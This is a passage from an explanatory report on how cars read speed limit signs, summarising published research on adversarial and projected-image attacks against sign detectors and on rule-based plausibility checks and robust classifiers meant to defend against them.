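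Because the car stores a sign after a single moment of recognition, an attacker trying to hide a sign has to defeat the detector during the whole approach. This also makes it easier to plant a false sign, which the detector only has to recognize for a moment.

The effect is simple to calculate. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let x be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. If the stretches are independent:

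chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With three stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, an attacker hides a real sign 12.5% of the time and plants a false one 87.5% of the time. With five stretches, the figures are about 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied more detailed versions of these formulas to measurements of printed stop signs outdoors. They estimated that one published method, tested against detectors it was not designed for, would succeed 12.4% of the time at hiding a sign and 64.2% of the time at making a false one appear. These rates are for laboratory detectors with memory added in the calculation, and the team did not test false-sign attacks on the four cars.

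Plausibility checks are more valuable for speed limits because the car remembers the sign it reads, so a brief misreading can have a lasting effect. Requiring the same result in several frames protects against a false reading that flickers, but if a car stores a sign after one second, a false reading that lasts that long gets through. A rule can still reject the stored value before the car displays it. A car that detects a sign from 30 m away at 35 mph has about two seconds before it reaches the sign, which is ample time to look up the road class.

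A camera may read the same altered sign differently during the approach, for example as 35 from a distance and as 85 close up. Wang and colleagues point out that the car then uses the last reading if later results replace earlier ones, and the first reading if they do not. A carmaker could treat the disagreement as a warning and apply stricter rules to that sign, but the study gives no indication that any of the four cars does this.

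### Projected signs and impossible numbers

Tests with projected images come closest to measuring a rule about numbers directly. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected pictures of speed limit signs in front of a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO. In one test on a city road with a 30 km/h limit, the device accepted a projected sign and displayed 90 km/h.

That reading of 90 km/h would fail several of the rules, because it was 60 km/h above the real limit and far too high for a city street. The 630 PRO apparently had no effective check on either point, or none that applied there. It also accepted signs in the wrong colors, though it rejected all seven wrong shapes the team tried. The consequences were limited because the device only warns the driver and does not control the car's speed.

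The team also projected 21 numbers that it believed were not used on real signs, to test whether the device would accept them. The results below also appear in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues.

| Projected number (km/h) | Displayed limit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4, 6 to 9 | none |
| 5 | 5 |
| 27, 43 | none |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
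| 88 | 80 |
| 150, 160, 170, 200 | none |
| 180, 190 | 110 |

Nassi and colleagues concluded that the system does not ignore such signs but classifies them as similar real ones. Their table supports this only in part, because the device displayed nothing for 15 of the 21 numbers. It never displayed a number that no country uses, as would be expected if it checked readings against a list of valid values. But a classifier with fixed sign types would do the same without a list, since it can only choose the nearest type or report no sign, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

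A rule that tests only the number can't catch an impossible value that the device has already misread as a plausible one. The device turned 180 into 110, which would look normal in a country that posts 110. The reading of 5 means that the device had a sign type for that value, which also turned up in Thatcham's test and in Barnden's car.

According to the researchers, as quoted in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye did not regard the projected signs as a fault and told them privately that the system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough." Their account fits Mobileye's response to McAfee, in which the company also judged the camera by whether it had read the sign as a person might. On that view, some other part of the car should decide whether a 90 makes sense on a city street.

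Nassi and colleagues suggested that cars could check signs against a shared database of reports from many drivers using a navigation app. They noted that this needs an internet connection and fails if somebody falsifies the car's satellite position. *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 paper by some of the same researchers, proposed a different defense, in which four small neural networks use an object's light, surface, depth and context to judge whether it is real. In the paper's tests, the combined networks recognized 99.4% of the objects they were meant to catch and raised no false alarms.

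The four networks, one of which uses context, test whether a physical sign is there, not whether the speed limit suits the road. McAfee's sign was a real metal sign with a strip of tape on it, so it would presumably have passed. A projected 90 on a city street should fail both this test and a plausibility check on the speed limit, while a projected 30 would fail only the test for a physical sign.

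### Logical rules added to a classifier

Researchers have measured how logical rules affect sign recognition in general, but not the reading of speed values. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a main classifier with simpler detectors for features such as a sign's shape and content, and links them with rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon." If the main classifier reports a stop sign but the shape detector finds no octagon, the mismatch is evidence that the classifier is wrong.

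The rules are of two types. A permissive rule says that a feature is enough to prove the sign, and a preventive rule says that the sign cannot be there without the feature. Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from examples. For every possible answer, the system adds up the weights of the classifier, if it agrees with that answer, and of all the rules that the answer satisfies. It then converts the totals into probabilities:

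probability of an answer ∝ e^(total weight)

In an example with invented weights, a classifier with a weight of 1 reports a stop sign, and the octagon rule has a weight of 2. If the shape detector finds an octagon, both "stop sign" and "no stop sign" satisfy the rule. "Stop sign" then totals 3 and "no stop sign" totals 2, so the probability of a stop sign is 73%. If the detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" breaks the rule and totals only 1, while "no stop sign" still totals 2, so the probability falls to 27%. A very large rule weight would reduce this probability almost to zero, and the rule would act like a fixed plausibility check.

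The team tested this on 12 types of German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones in one version. When stop signs had stickers on them, the main classifier was right 5% of the time on its own and 87.5% of the time with the rules. Accuracy on the unaltered signs in this test stayed at 100%. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of only about 40 images. A classifier that the team had trained specifically against covered patches was also effective, reaching 90% without the rules and 100% with them.

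The results were less favorable for small digital changes to the images. At one strength of attack, the rules raised accuracy from 43% to 72%, but on unaltered images accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.3%. This 1.1-point loss is the equivalent of false rejections. With these weights, the rules would improve overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 4% of all images. Setting the system to expect fewer attacks would change the weights and presumably reduce both the gain and the loss. That setting would matter a great deal on public roads, where altered signs are very rare.

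Gürel and colleagues also proved that adding more detectors brings the system close to perfect accuracy. In the simplest case, with n detectors of each type, each with a truth rate α and a false rate ε:

accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

If α − ε is 0.5, five detectors of each type guarantee about 92%. But the proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors. The errors of the speed limit rules in the digit count are not independent, because the national maximum, the state maximum, the jump limit and the road-class cap all accept the same misread 45. More rules of this kind would not catch it. A check that uses different evidence, such as traffic speed, would have a better chance, though still a small one when the difference is only 10 mph.

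The published experiment provides little evidence about misread speed limits because, within each country, a 35 sign and an 85 sign have the same shape and colors and differ by one digit. A rule about shape can distinguish a speed limit sign from a stop sign, but not one limit from another. A detector for the sign's content might help by reading the digits a second time, but it would still check only the image, not the road. The framework could include a rule such as "a limit of 85 requires a highway," with a road-type detector or a map as the second source, but Gürel and colleagues did not test such a rule.

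Related research has also focused on the sign itself. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) aims to prove how much an attacker can change the output of classifiers joined by logical rules. It reports that exact calculation in such systems can be extremely slow, whereas a plausibility check needs only a comparison or two. *CARE* (2022) builds on Gürel and colleagues and uses variational inference, a faster approximation. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) applies inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns logical rules from examples instead of getting them from an engineer.

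The newest methods use language to give the classifier general knowledge. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) adapted vision-language models, which process both images and text, to driving tasks, including sign recognition. Under attack, their accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for ordinary networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) used written descriptions of signs only during training, so the finished classifier needs no extra computing power in the car. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 13 percentage points. Such classifiers would leave fewer errors for a plausibility check to catch, but the check would still be needed because they classify only the image of the sign and would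 accept a correctly read limit that belongs to another road.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to measure how many wrong speed limit readings a plausibility check catches in a car, or how many correct ones it rejects. Thatcham measured the displayed limits, Wang and colleagues measured hidden signs, and Gürel and colleagues measured rules about other features. The 40% and 0.5% in the base-rate example are invented because nobody has published real values.

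An outside tester could at least find out whether a car has a rule on national limits. Some European cars let the driver select the country in a menu. On a closed track, the tester could show such a car the same 110 sign twice, once with the country set to Germany and once with it set to Britain. If the car displayed 110 only under the German setting, it must be using the country to decide which readings to accept. Showing the car a 35 sign followed by an 85, and then a 65 followed by an 85, could similarly reveal a rule against large jumps.

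Measuring how often the rules are right is harder, because it requires the readings the car discards as well as those it displays. Carmakers can record both, but they would also need a lot of driving. If 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong, a fleet has to pass about 40,000 signs to collect 40 wrong readings. Even then, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.
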